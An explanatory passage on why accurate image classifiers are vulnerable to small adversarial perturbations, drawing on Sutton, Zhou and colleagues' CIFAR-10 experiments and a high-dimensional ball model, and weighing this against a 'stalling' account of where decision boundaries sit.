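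Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested this on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. For every image they could attack, they found the length of a successful perturbation and tried 2,000 random ones one, two, five and ten times as long. In the aeroplane and cat network, which they describe as broadly representative, most images were vulnerable to small attacks, but random perturbations even ten times as long mostly failed. If the boundary were perfectly flat, the random perturbations should have failed practically every time. The exceptions suggest that the boundary is curved, or that the attack overestimated some distances.

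Sutton and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images, even in large amounts, did not seem to reduce vulnerability significantly either, and accuracy fell a lot. Noise rarely moves a confidently classified image close to the boundary, so it restores much less of that image's weight than adversarial training does.

They also proved that accuracy, vulnerability and resistance to noise can occur together without any training. Their model draws the points of each class from a ball of radius 1, with the two centres 2ε apart, and puts a flat boundary halfway between them. With ε = 0.05 in two dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would be little better than guessing. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so nearly all the points are on the correct side, about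 0.05 from the boundary.

If the points are spread evenly through the balls, the classifier gets about 99.7% of them right, but an attacker can change the classification of about 99.7% of them with a perturbation no longer than 0.1. Adding random perturbations of length up to 0.5 raises the error rate only from about 0.3% to 0.7%. Sutton and colleagues proved similar results for less even distributions and for some curved boundaries. They also showed that, given enough dimensions, a perturbation that pushes one point far enough past the boundary will almost always work on other points of the same class.

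In this model, stalling isn't needed to explain the vulnerability, because even the best boundary is close to almost every point. But the model assumes that the classes themselves are very close together. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 83.2% accuracy at 3/255, which suggests that most of those images don't have to be so near a boundary. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training puts a boundary so close to them.

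The argument about noise is compatible with stalling because it applies regardless of what brought the boundary close. It also limits how close a stalled boundary can be. Sutton and colleagues found that random noise caused a substantial number of errors, regardless of the number of dimensions, in a version of their model where the two classes are half-balls with no gap between them. An image at a flat boundary would change class about half the time under the slightest noise. Training images that withstand noise must therefore have some input margin, even if it is small enough for an attacker to cross unnoticed.
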